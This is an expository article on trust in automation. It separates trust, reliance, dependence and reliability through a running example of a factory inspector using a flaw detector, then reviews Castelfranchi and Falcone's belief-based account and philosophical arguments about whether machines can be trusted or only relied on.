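# Trust in automation as dependence, and what one must know about a machine's reliability to rely on it

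## What trust, reliance, dependence and reliability mean

Trust in automation is the attitude people take towards machines that do part of their work, from autopilots and alarm systems to chatbots. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have investigated it since the 1970s, largely to find out why operators follow machines that fail and ignore machines that work. Philosophers and computer scientists have contributed theoretical work. Some of them treat trust as a form of dependence, in which whether one party achieves its goal depends on what another party, human or machine, does. These fields use the words trust, reliance, dependence and reliability in different ways.

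An example helps to distinguish these terms. A factory inspector passes or rejects metal parts using an automated flaw detector, which scans each part and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Working alone, the inspector judges 90 per cent of the parts correctly, and each judgement takes one unit of effort. Following the detector saves that effort. The inspector wants to pass sound parts and reject flawed ones, and has to decide how much of the sorting to leave to the machine.

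### Trust as an attitude

The usual starting point is Lee and See's review article *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. The agent can be a person or a machine. In the factory, the goal is correct sorting. The inspector is uncertain which of the detector's outputs are wrong, and is vulnerable because someone will have to answer for a cracked part that leaves the factory. Researchers on AI still use this definition. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who put health questions to language models, adopts it, along with the claim that reliance, unlike trust, is behaviour.

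Earlier authors had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude because an overworked operator may hand a task to a machine whether or not they trust it, and a researcher who equates trust with handing over the task will mistake the effect of workload for trust.

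The philosopher Paul Dumouchel, whose view Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario discuss in *On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence* (2023), instead holds that to trust is to act in a way that gives another agent power over us. Without the act, we would be less vulnerable or not vulnerable at all. This view has some merit, but if trust is the act, we cannot ask whether trust explains the act, which is the question most of the experiments address.

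Lee and See name three grounds for trusting a machine: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record and how predictably it has served the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use. An inspector might trust an ultrasonic flaw detector because it caught the last thirty cracks (performance), because ultrasound echoes change where the metal has a void (process), or because the maker designed it for castings of this kind (purpose). Lee and See match these grounds to the three that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had earlier given for trust between people, which are ability, integrity and benevolence. For a flaw detector, though, benevolence can only mean the benevolence of its designers.

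The grounds support one another. A good record is some evidence of a sound mechanism, and someone who understands the mechanism can estimate how well the detector will do on a part unlike any it has scanned. In this scheme, reliability is one item under performance. An inspector could know the detector's exact success rate and still have no reason to think the rate will hold for a new alloy.

Trust can also be too high or too low for the machine. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and "specificity" for how closely trust follows differences between the machine's functions and changes in the machine over time. Suppose the detector finds surface cracks well and internal voids badly. An inspector who trusts it equally for both will trust it too much on voids or too little on cracks, even if that level of trust matches its average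 performance.

### Reliance as action, dependence as a relation

Reliance is acting or planning on the supposition that the detector will perform. The inspector relies on it when she sends a part out because no alarm came, or promises a customer 500 parts by Friday. Philosophers often use the word differently. Biccheri and colleagues report a common view that reliance is a predictive expectation about the trustee, and that trust always includes it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes trust as reliance "plus some extra factor". Whether a machine can ever qualify for that extra factor is a separate dispute. If reliance is instead an action, trust need not include it.

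The inspector depends on the detector when what the detector does affects whether the inspector succeeds, even if the inspector has not noticed. Engineers treat dependence as a matter of degree. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects, or would affect, A's. This ranges from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none, where B cannot make A fail.

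Suppose the inspector has 100 parts to sort in a shift but only enough effort to sort 60 without the detector. The other 40 can be sorted only by using the detector's output. The inspector thinks the detector is poor, but still depends on it to sort all 100, even before deciding whether to use it. If the inspector leaves the 40 parts unsorted, there is dependence without trust or reliance.

If the inspector gives in and sorts the forty parts by the detector's results, without thinking any better of it than before, the inspector is relying on it without trusting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, also note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found reliance without trust in interviews with eight computer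 science graduate students. One of them called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nothing else at two in the morning.

The same students also described trust without reliance. They thought highly of their human teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. Pal and colleagues had only eight interviews and went by what the students said they did. That is enough to show that both patterns occur, but not how common either is. Lee and See mention more ordinary reasons for not using a trusted machine. Operators may intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or the effort of doing so may outweigh the benefit. For example, an inspector with three parts left to check will judge them by eye if the detector needs ten minutes to warm up.

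Avižienis and colleagues define A's trust in B as A's "accepted dependence" on B. The acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling if A has no alternative to B. They treat the extent to which A fails to provide for B's failures as a measure of that trust. By this measure, the reluctant inspector who sorts forty parts by the detector, with no backup, trusts it completely for those parts. The definition works well enough in systems design, where A is often itself a machine and the practical question is whether anyone has arranged a backup. But it does not take into account the inspector's low opinion of the detector, so what Avižienis and colleagues call trust is closer to reliance as described above.

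It is more doubtful that someone can trust a machine without depending on it. A visitor touring the plant may believe that the detector works well, but none of the visitor's goals depend on it. Lee and See hold that trust is relevant only when the truster depends on the trustee for something that affects the truster's goals. On their account, the visitor believes the detector is reliable but does not trust it.

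### "Dependence" as behaviour

Much of the experimental literature uses "dependence" to mean a behaviour. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, defines it as acting on a system's recommendation or using the automation. Researchers measure it by counting how often people agree with an aid or switch it on, and sometimes by tracking how long they look at it. "Dependent behaviour" is a safer name, because people may follow an aid they could easily do without or neglect one they badly need, so these measures don't show whether people need the machine to achieve their goals. Patton also argues that this behaviour correlates too weakly with trust to serve as a measure of it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a psychological scale of "dependency" on generative AI, which includes mental preoccupation with the tool, and advises researchers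 to distinguish dependency from both trust and reliance.

People can depend on a machine that gives alarms in two ways. Compliance is acting on an alarm. This literature confusingly uses "reliance" to mean taking no precautions while the machine is silent. The inspector complies by rejecting a part when the alarm sounds, and relies in this narrow sense by passing a part because it did not. Joachim Meyer raised the distinction as a possibility after an experiment with a warning indicator, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and set it out more fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

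Each response ought to follow its own probability, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). For compliance it is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a part has a flaw given an alarm. For narrow reliance it is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that a part is sound given silence. Let *p* be the share of parts with flaws, *h* the share of flawed parts that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of sound parts that do. Bayes' theorem then gives:

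PPV = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *h*)*p*)

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 parts, 100 of them flawed, and correctly classifies 90 per cent of the flawed parts and 90 per cent of the sound ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only half its alarms are correct. It stays silent on 820 parts, of which 10 are flawed, so its silence is correct almost 99 per cent of the time. An inspector who knows only that the detector is "90 per cent reliable" does not know how often its alarms are correct or how often its silence is.

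People's compliance and reliance are less independent than the two probabilities are. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students search blurred images for a target digit, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat". The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students responded to red ones. But the group whose red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time made no use of the green cues either, although 90 per cent of those were correct. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a similar imbalance when students had to watch a gauge while doing another task. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and narrow reliance, while an aid that missed failures appeared to reduce only narrow reliance. The groups were small, about fifteen people each in one experiment and eight in the other, and the tasks were artificial,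 but the results agree. They suggest that false alarms not only make people neglect later alarms, the "cry wolf" effect, but also make them rely less on the aid when it indicates that nothing is wrong.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two main failures of reliance misuse and disuse, and both terms are still used. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it badly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the fault is, as with the 90 false alarms above. Lee and See give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators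 rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, observed both misuse and disuse in a task similar to the inspector's. Participants used an automated aid to find defects in test data and estimate their size. They agreed with the aid's errors and disagreed with correct information from it, which made their sizing of defects less reliable than it could have been with the aid.

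It is less clear what counts as misuse in a single case. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, an inspector who always follows a detector that is right 99 times in 100 over-relies about once in every hundred parts. Lee and See tie misuse to the violation of some critical assumption, as when an operator unwittingly runs the detector on an alloy it cannot handle. By their standard, the inspector may not have misused the detector. Counting case by case is a reasonable way to measure results, but it seems too strict as a standard of good judgement, because the inspector may have no way to tell which output is wrong.

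### Reliability and dependability

A machine's reliability is how often it succeeds at a stated task under stated conditions. Biccheri and colleagues trace the engineering study of reliability to around 1950 and to the vacuum tube, which made many new electronic devices possible but was also the main source of their failures. Engineers commonly express reliability as a mean time to failure, or as a function R(*t*), the probability that a system runs from its start until time *t* without failing. This probability can be much lower than the success rate per task. If a detector classifies 99 per cent of parts correctly and its errors are independent, the probability that it classifies 100 parts without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

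As systems grew larger and included more software, engineers wanted a broader notion, and the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie suggested "dependability". In a 1992 book, which Biccheri and colleagues quote, he equated it with a computer system's trustworthiness, "such that reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". Reliability, meaning continuity of correct service, became one attribute of dependability, alongside others such as availability, safety and maintainability. A detector that breaks down once in two years but takes three months to repair does better on reliability than on availability. A detector that rarely errs may be reliable but still unsafe if its errors are on brake parts.

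Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues keep the reference to justified trust and add an alternative definition, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The two definitions will usually give the same result for a detector with a long and well-kept record, but they can give different results for an excellent new detector that nobody has tested. The new detector is dependable by the alternative definition because it avoids unacceptable failures from its first day, but it is much less obvious that anyone can *justifiably* rely on it that day.

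Two questions remain open. The first is what dependence adds to belief, which an account of trust should explain. The visitor and the inspector may hold exactly the same belief about the detector, but only the inspector depends on it to achieve a goal. The second question, raised by the untested detector, is what the inspector must know about its reliability, and about the conditions under which it is reliable, before passing a part because no alarm sounded.

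## Trust as a set of beliefs that includes dependence: Castelfranchi and Falcone

The Italian cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone have argued since the late 1990s that trust consists of beliefs and goals, and that one of the beliefs is that the truster depends on the trustee. They meant the account to apply both to human psychology and to software agents that must choose which other agents to give work to. *Principles of trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) starts with reliance on objects and tools and works up to trust between people, which can rest on morality and reputation. They have kept tools in the theory ever since, and argue in a handbook chapter, *Trust* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2020), that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as one another. Their account therefore treats the inspector's flaw detector as an ordinary trustee.

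### The goal and the beliefs

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) break trust down into separate beliefs. A truster always trusts a trustee to do something that would achieve a goal, and they call the action and the goal together a task. Only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, because an agent without goals has nothing at stake in what the trustee does. The trustee needs neither goals nor beliefs, and in their book *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010) require only that its behaviour can cause some effect. After reviewing an analysis of 72 published definitions of trust, they also complain in the book that authors often omit the goal or take it for granted.

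To trust the detector with the sorting, the inspector must believe that it can tell flawed parts from sound ones (competence) and that it will do so on this shift, rather than jam or sit in standby (disposition). She must also believe that she depends on it (dependence) and that the parts will end up correctly sorted because of it (fulfilment).

Dependence can be strong or weak. It is strong if the inspector cannot reach the goal without the detector, as with the forty parts she has no effort left to judge by eye. It is weak if she could manage alone but does better by relying on the detector, as with the other sixty, where it saves her effort. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), expected software agents to be useful mainly where dependence is strong. They thought users would need agents for jobs that required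 local and up-to-date knowledge, expertise or speed of reaction that the users lacked, and not merely for boring jobs they could do themselves.

The fulfilment belief can exist without the others. An inspector who knows that the foundry almost never casts a bad part may be confident that today's parts are fine without having any confidence in the detector. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this trust *that* something will happen, and distinguish it from trust *in* whatever is supposed to make it happen.

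If the trustee has a mind, trust requires three more beliefs. If the inspector leaves the sorting to a colleague, she must believe that he intends to do it, that he will not change his mind halfway through, and that he believes he can do it, since it is hard to trust someone who has no confidence in himself. She needs none of these beliefs to trust the detector, and her belief about its disposition is simply a belief about how the mechanism will behave.

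### Evaluation, decision and delegation

Lee and See class trust as an attitude, and Dumouchel classes it as an act. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept both as layers of one notion. The first layer is an attitude, made up of an evaluation of the trustee and an expectation about what it will do. Based on that attitude, the truster may decide to rely on the trustee, then act on that decision, and finally form a social relation with the trustee. An inspector can reach one layer without going on to the next.

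The act of relying is what they call delegation. An agent delegates when it needs or likes an action of another agent and gives that action a place in its own plan. This sounds as though the other agent has to be told, but it does not. Falcone and Castelfranchi define *weak delegation* by six conditions, all of them in the mind of the one who delegates. Applied to the inspector, they are these:

- she has the goal of getting the parts sorted;
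- she believes that the detector has the power to sort them;
- she believes that it will do so in time;
- she prefers to get them sorted by the detector;
- she adopts the goal of getting them sorted that way;
- she adopts the goal of not sorting them herself.

The first four conditions make up the inspector's trust, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call the potential for relying on the detector. The last two make up her decision to rely on it. If the trustee is a cognitive agent, she must also believe that it intends to do the job.

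Weak delegation requires no request, agreement or even contact. If the inspector notices that a colleague further up the line always throws out dented castings, and she stops looking for dents, she has delegated that check to him without his knowing it. *Strict delegation*, by contrast, rests on an agreement, which means both parties believe that the trustee has accepted the task and has a commitment to the truster to carry it out. A flaw detector cannot accept a task, but the inspector can weakly delegate one to it, so it can be a trustee.

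Delegation also varies in how much is left for the agent to decide. The inspector can have the detector run one fixed scan, or she can give an AI agent the goal of finding flaws and let it choose the scans. In the second case she also delegates some of the planning, so she needs a good opinion of the agent's choices as well as its sensors. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the better an agent is at solving problems for itself, the more likely it is to deliver something other than exactly what its user had in mind. Delegation also varies in who checks the work. The inspector can re-examine some of the parts herself, have a third party do it, leave the checking to the detector, or not check at all.

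### The degree of trust

Since beliefs can be more or less certain, trust can be stronger or weaker. Castelfranchi and Falcone measure it by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × performance

Each number is how credible the truster finds one belief. Opportunity is the belief that circumstances will let the trustee do the job. Ability is the belief that the trustee is competent, and performance is the belief that it will actually act. For a trustee with a mind, the performance number is the product of two others, one for the belief that the trustee intends to act and one for the belief that it will persist.

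Suppose the inspector is 95 per cent sure that the castings will arrive clean enough to scan. She is 90 per cent sure that the detector will classify a clean casting correctly, and equally sure that it will complete the scan without jamming. Her degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. This is lower than any of the three probabilities, and lower than her own 90 per cent when she inspects by eye. Whether the effort saved by using the detector makes up for the difference depends on how serious the errors are.

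A foundry, by contrast, has a newer detector that hardly ever jams (0.99) and is better at telling flaws from sound metal (0.95), but the castings often reach it covered in sand, so the opportunity term is only 0.82. The product is again about 0.77. If both plants install a washer that raises the opportunity term to 0.99, the foundry's figure rises to 0.93 and the factory's only to 0.80. The factory would do better to service its detector or replace the sensor. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish between *internal* trust, in the trustee's own powers, and *external* trust, in the circumstances. One can make up for the other, so a truster needs less confidence in the trustee where the surroundings are safe, but the remedy for a shortage of trust depends on which kind is lacking.

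The multiplication is right only if the three beliefs are independent, a strong assumption that Castelfranchi and Falcone state. In the factory, the chances of failure are 5, 10 and 10 per cent. If the failures never coincide, they spoil a quarter of the scans and the true figure is 0.75. If they coincide as much as possible, because sand causes both the jams and the misreadings, they spoil only a tenth and the figure is 0.90. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves observe that a capable trustee can create its own opportunities and deal with obstacles, which is a reason to expect the beliefs to be connected. To avoid assuming independence, the inspector can ask how likely the detector is to classify correctly *given* that the casting is clean, and how likely it is to finish *given* both. Multiplying those figures is always correct, but she has to know more to obtain them, and washing the castings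 may change all three at once.

Castelfranchi and Falcone intend a belief's credibility to express both the probability of the fact and the truster's trust in the belief itself, but these can differ. An inspector who has watched the detector get 9,000 castings out of 10,000 right and one who has watched it get 9 out of 10 right may both put its ability at 0.9, but the second has much weaker grounds. If she lowers her figure for that reason, a low score could mean either that the detector is poor and needs repair or that it is unfamiliar and needs testing.

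### How much risk to accept

The decision to rely depends on more than the degree of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone regard it as a bet in which the truster must accept some risk of losing. They reject the psychologist Morton Deutsch's influential 1958 definition, which confined trust to bets in which failure would hurt more than success would help. Under that definition, the inspector could not trust the detector to sort paper clips, because a mistake would do little harm. Castelfranchi and Falcone think she can, and that she needs less trust to rely on it for paper clips than for brake parts.

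For serious cases, Castelfranchi and Falcone also add a threshold of *acceptable damage*. A truster will not risk a loss above this threshold, however unlikely it is and however much she stands to gain. Suppose relying on the detector saves one unit of effort per brake part, but carries a one in ten million chance of missing a crack that would do a million units of damage. The expected damage is a tenth of a unit per part, which is less than the effort saved, but an inspector whose limit is 100,000 units will still not rely on the detector.

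People do reason like this, and a designer might understandably build such a limit into a software agent, but it is harder to apply consistently. The inspector can also miss a crack by eye, so a limit that rules out every option that could end in a failed brake rules out her own judgement as well as the detector's. The limit helps her choose only if some option avoids the damage altogether, such as scrapping the batch; otherwise she still has to compare probabilities.

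The limit also affects what counts as too much trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone find two kinds of over-confidence. The truster may think better of the trustee than it deserves, which is a failure of calibration in Lee and See's sense. Or she may judge it correctly and still risk too much on a poor chance of success. No amount of information about the detector will correct this second error, because it lies in the risk she accepts. They add that a truster can also gather more evidence than she needs, and should stop when the likely improvement in her decision no longer seems worth the time and effort. So how much the inspector ought to find out about the detector's reliability depends partly on how much time and effort that takes.

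### Williamson's challenge

If a degree of trust is a number between 0 and 1 that goes into a decision, it looks very much like a probability, and the word "trust" may be unnecessary. The economist Oliver Williamson thought it was unnecessary in commerce. In passages that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, he calls "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms and would keep the word "trust" for relationships with family, friends and lovers. In other dealings, he argues, people estimate the risks and decide whether to take them: "Reference to trust adds nothing." One of his examples is a girl who accepts a young man's company and so runs a risk of assault. He says she either miscalculated or didn't think of a polite refusal quickly enough.

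Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right to drop the word "trust" if trust were only subjective probability. But they argue that a probability must be based on something. They imagine the girl's anxious father questioning his son, who goes to the same school as the young man. The father asks about the young man's upbringing, character and morals, not about the probability of an assault or the colour of the young man's car. A theory that begins with the probability cannot explain why some information bears on it and other information does not, or why training, a promise or a contract should change it. Nor can it show anyone how to raise it.

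This is a good argument about where the estimate comes from, but a less convincing one about the decision, because Williamson could accept all of it. Facts about the young man's character are evidence, and once the father has used them to estimate the risk, he may not need them again to make the decision.

So Castelfranchi and Falcone need the stronger claim, which they also make, that people facing the *same* overall probability of success may decide differently depending on what makes up that probability. One person says, "I completely trust him, but the task is impossible." Another says that the task is easy but the man is not capable of it. Even if the chance of success is equal, a truster might rely on him in one case and refuse in the other. Castelfranchi and Falcone offer no experiment, but the prediction is plausible. It is doubtful, though, whether such a truster would have a good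 reason to treat the two cases differently.

Both inspectors start from 0.77, yet it makes sense for the one at the foundry to buy a washer and for the one at the factory not to. Williamson can account for this difference by giving each option its own probability in the calculation, since "wash the castings and then rely" has a probability of 0.93 at the foundry and 0.80 at the factory. If each inspector could only rely or not rely, once, on the same terms and for the same stakes, it would be hard to find a reason for them to choose differently. Someone might mind being let down by a bad machine more than by bad luck with the sand, perhaps because the manager will blame her for it, but then the stakes are not the same.

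The acceptable-damage limit does not support the stronger claim either. It makes the decision depart from a simple weighing of averages because of the size of the loss, whatever the trustee is like. For a single choice among fixed options, the probabilities, the stakes and the truster's attitude to risk seem to be enough. The inspector uses the separate beliefs before that choice, to decide which options to consider, and after it, to judge how far to change her estimate when a new alloy arrives, since two detectors with the same score now can then have very different scores.

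### Does trust need a goal?

Andrew Jones, a computer scientist at King's College London, raises a different objection in *Trust revisited*. He accepts treating trust as belief but denies that the truster must have an intended goal. He proposes that the core of trust is the belief that some rule applies to the trustee and the belief that the trustee will conform to it. The rule may be a mere regularity in how the trustee normally behaves in a certain situation. It may also be an obligation, such as the duty to repay a debt, or the standards of a role, such as a doctor's.

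Jones's last case, trust in what someone communicates, fits an alarm fairly well. By convention, an alarm from the detector means that the part has a flaw. The inspector trusts the alarm if she knows this convention and believes that the alarm conforms to it. The detector has no duty to tell the truth, but Jones's account does not require one. He compares the way a message ought to be true to the way meat ought to be ready after ninety minutes in the oven, in the sense that something has gone wrong if it isn't.

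None of these cases mentions a goal of the truster's. The visitor to the plant, who doesn't depend on the detector for anything, trusts it by Jones's definition but not by Castelfranchi and Falcone's. Jones's definition fits ordinary speech better here, at least in that nobody would find it odd for the visitor to say "I'd trust that machine."

Regularities can be unwelcome, which is a difficulty for Jones's definition of trust. An inspector may have noticed that the detector jams every Monday morning and be quite sure that it will keep doing so, but she does not trust it to jam. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to this sort of definition because it would count a forecast of something one dreads as trust. Jones allows those who think trust requires something at stake to add a further element to his analysis, that the truster considers the trustee's conformity to be in her interest. He distinguishes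 this from an intention, which guides what she does.

With that addition the two sides are closer than they look. Castelfranchi and Falcone recognise a *passive* trust, in which the truster hands over no task and only expects to come to no harm. People who live next to a chemical plant may trust its safety valves in this way without making any plan that involves them. Their wish to be safe counts as a goal for Castelfranchi and Falcone and as an interest for Jones. Jones does establish that trust need not involve an intention to get something done by means of the trustee; that intention belongs to delegation. Later formal work has still kept the goal. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues turned Castelfranchi and Falcone's account into a logic of trust and reputation, with the goal as one of its basic concepts.

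### What the dependence belief explains

The belief about dependence raises a similar doubt. Two inspectors might have the same high opinion of the detector. The first is tired and has a hundred parts to sort, while the second has only three, enjoys the work and needs no help. Only the first believes she depends on the detector, so by the full list of beliefs only she trusts it. Yet the second might well say that she trusts the detector but has no use for it. The belief about dependence seems to explain why the first inspector relies on the detector, without making her trust it any more than the second does.

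Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula supports the objection, because it has terms for opportunity, ability and performance but none for dependence. An inspector who comes to need the detector more does not trust it more as a result, and it would be worrying if she did. They also say that trust *in* the trustee, strictly speaking, seems to consist only of the beliefs about competence and disposition.

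Castelfranchi and Falcone can reply by distinguishing the layers of trust. Evaluation needs no belief about dependence, but the decision to rely makes little sense without one, since there is no point in handing over a task that one can do as well and as easily oneself. On this reply, dependence is part of trust only when "trust" means the decision or the act. Castelfranchi and Falcone, however, include dependence before any decision. They count the preference for getting the job done through the trustee as part of trust, and explain that preference as a belief that one depends on the trustee.

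Weak dependence raises a further problem. If the inspector believes that she weakly depends on the detector, she believes that she does better by relying on it than by not relying on it. She cannot know this until she has judged how accurate the detector is and weighed its errors against the effort saved, so the belief is more a result of her deliberation than an input to it. She can recognize strong dependence, however, before forming any view of how well the detector would sort the last forty parts, because she only has to see that she has no means of sorting them herself.

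### Believed, one-sided and mutual dependence

The dependence discussed so far is one the truster believes in, perhaps mistakenly. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, separate *objective* from *subjective* dependence. One agent objectively depends on another for a task if it lacks the power to do the task, or could do it only less conveniently, while the other has that power, whether or not either of them knows it. Subjective dependence is what the agent believes about its dependence, and this belief guides what it does. An inspector who has lost confidence in her own eyes may think she needs a detector that is in fact worse than she is. Another may depend on a filter she has never heard of, which removes electrical noise from the scans.

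Falcone and Castelfranchi count an agent as having the power to do a task only if its probability of success is above some high threshold, so by their definition nobody can objectively depend on a hopeless detector. Engineers would disagree, because if the plant has wired the reject gate to the detector, a hopeless detector will ruin the sorting, and this is what Avižienis and colleagues mean by dependence. Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition suits someone looking for a partner who could help, whereas someone designing a safe plant needs to know what could do harm.

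Dependence can also involve several trustees. Suppose two detectors each work on 90 per cent of days, independently of each other. If the inspector needs only one of them, she has a working detector on 99 per cent of days. If she needs both, one for cracks and one for voids, both work on only 81 per cent of days.

Two agents can also depend on each other. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this dependence *reciprocal* when the agents need each other for different goals, which is the basis of exchange, and *mutual* when they need each other for the same goal, which is the basis of cooperation. In mutual dependence, neither agent gains by letting the other down. The inspector's dependence on the detector is one-sided, because the detector has no goals that she could help or hinder. Falcone and Castelfranchi model artificial agents that do have goals, and people could have reciprocal or mutual dependence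 with those agents.

Even a machine without goals may need a person's help to do its part. In a 2014 article on what they call coactive design, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues offered a method for analysing such interdependence in joint work. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration* (2024), describe a scale from complete independence through optional to required interdependence. Interdependence is required when neither team member can do an action competently alone but they can do it together. For example, the detector may be able to pick up an echo from inside a casting but need the inspector, who cannot see inside, to turn the casting over. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula considers the detector's ability separately from the inspector's contribution, which would be misleading in this case. The formula could include her help only among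 the detector's opportunities, as if it were an external condition.

*Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* extends Johnson and Bradshaw's method with a list of what makes a team member trustworthy in a given context: competence, willingness and external factors. These are close to the three terms of the formula, but here they apply to the person as well as the machine. They help a designer decide whether the person, the machine or both together should do an action. Some researchers argue that managing interdependence well also helps people trust a machine to the right degree. For example, an inspector who turns the castings herself would presumably notice in which positions the detector performs worse. But Verhagen et al. pointed out in 2024 that there was little empirical research to confirm that managing interdependence has this effect on trust.

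## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

On Castelfranchi and Falcone's account the inspector can trust her flaw detector, because a trustee needs neither goals nor a mind. Many philosophers think she can only rely on it. Their usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to have some further attitude towards them, such as confidence in their goodwill.
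2. This further attitude makes sense only towards something with motives or commitments of its own, and machines have none.
3. So people can rely on machines, but it is a mistake to trust them.

Those who argue that machines can only be relied on accept that people talk of trusting them. As Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, they say that a driver who "trusts" the engine to start is either speaking metaphorically or crediting the engine with abilities it lacks.

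### Goodwill, commitment and betrayal

A well-known example supporting the first premise is that the people of Königsberg supposedly set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk because he was so punctual. Annette Baier used it in 1986 to show that one can rely on a person without trusting him. If Kant had stayed in bed one day, his neighbours would have got the time wrong, but he would not have betrayed them, since he did not walk for their benefit. On Baier's view, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards us.

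In 2014 Katherine Hawley proposed that trust depends on commitment rather than goodwill. Trusting and distrusting a colleague to recheck the castings both involve believing that he has a commitment to recheck them, but we rely on him to meet it only if we trust him. If he has no such commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, however regularly he rechecks them. A colleague who dislikes the inspector but has given his word would satisfy Hawley's condition but not Baier's. A flaw detector satisfies neither, because it has no goodwill and has made no commitment.

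Both proposals help explain a contrast Richard Holton drew in 1994 between the disappointment we feel when something we merely rely on fails and the betrayal we may feel when someone we trust lets us down.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the argument to artificial intelligence. It criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked that AI technology itself be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan lists five components of trust. The truster has confidence that the trustee will do something, believes the trustee is competent to do it, is vulnerable to what the trustee does, may feel betrayed if the trustee fails, and expects the trustee to act from a certain kind of motive. "Rational" accounts, which treat trust as a prediction, require only the first three. "Affective" and "normative" accounts both add possible betrayal.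 Affective accounts, such as Baier's, also require a motive of goodwill, while normative accounts require a commitment to the relationship with the truster.

An AI system can meet the three conditions of the rational accounts. Ryan argues that it cannot meet the affective accounts' requirement that the trustee be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, because nothing matters to an AI system. Nor can it meet the normative accounts' requirement that the trustee be something we can appropriately blame. Ryan also borrows a case from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani would feel let down, but concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, since the robot's programming left it no alternative.

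That leaves the rational accounts, which Ryan argues describe only reliance. In Nancy Potter's example, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the law. The women can rely on him, but a rational account would have to say that they also trust him, which seems wrong if they know his motive.

In 2020, Ryan confined the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. The general-purpose models now in use do not fit that division well, but the argument applies to them too if nothing matters to them and nobody can sensibly blame them, because it does not depend on how many tasks a system can do.

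### Trust without reliance

Thompson (2017), in *Trust without Reliance*, disputes the first premise, arguing that reliance often accompanies trust but is not necessary for it. Suppose the inspector completely trusts a colleague to spot cracks, but company rules require her to examine every brake part herself. She does so and ignores his results. If relying on him means acting on the supposition that he will spot the cracks, she trusts him without relying on him.

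Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, calls the standard view "Reliance Plus" and argues that it cannot account for uncertainty. On Hawley's version, once the inspector believes that a new colleague has a commitment to recheck the castings, she either relies on him to do it, which is trust, or does not, which is distrust. But she may not have made up her mind. Kirton explains this by arguing that "trust" can mean either an activity of relying or a state of assurance, and that distrust is the opposite of assurance, not of reliance. An inspector with nobody else to ask may therefore rely on a colleague and distrust him at the same time.

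A less successful objection comes from Baratella, Amaral and colleagues, who argue in *The Many Facets of Trust* that trust is not reliance plus some extra factor. They point out that someone who relies on a thing can keep looking for evidence that it is reliable, whereas if Tom keeps checking whether Mary has kept his secret, he does not trust her. But this example, like Baier's, shows only that one can rely without trusting. The extra factor might be that the truster stops looking for evidence.

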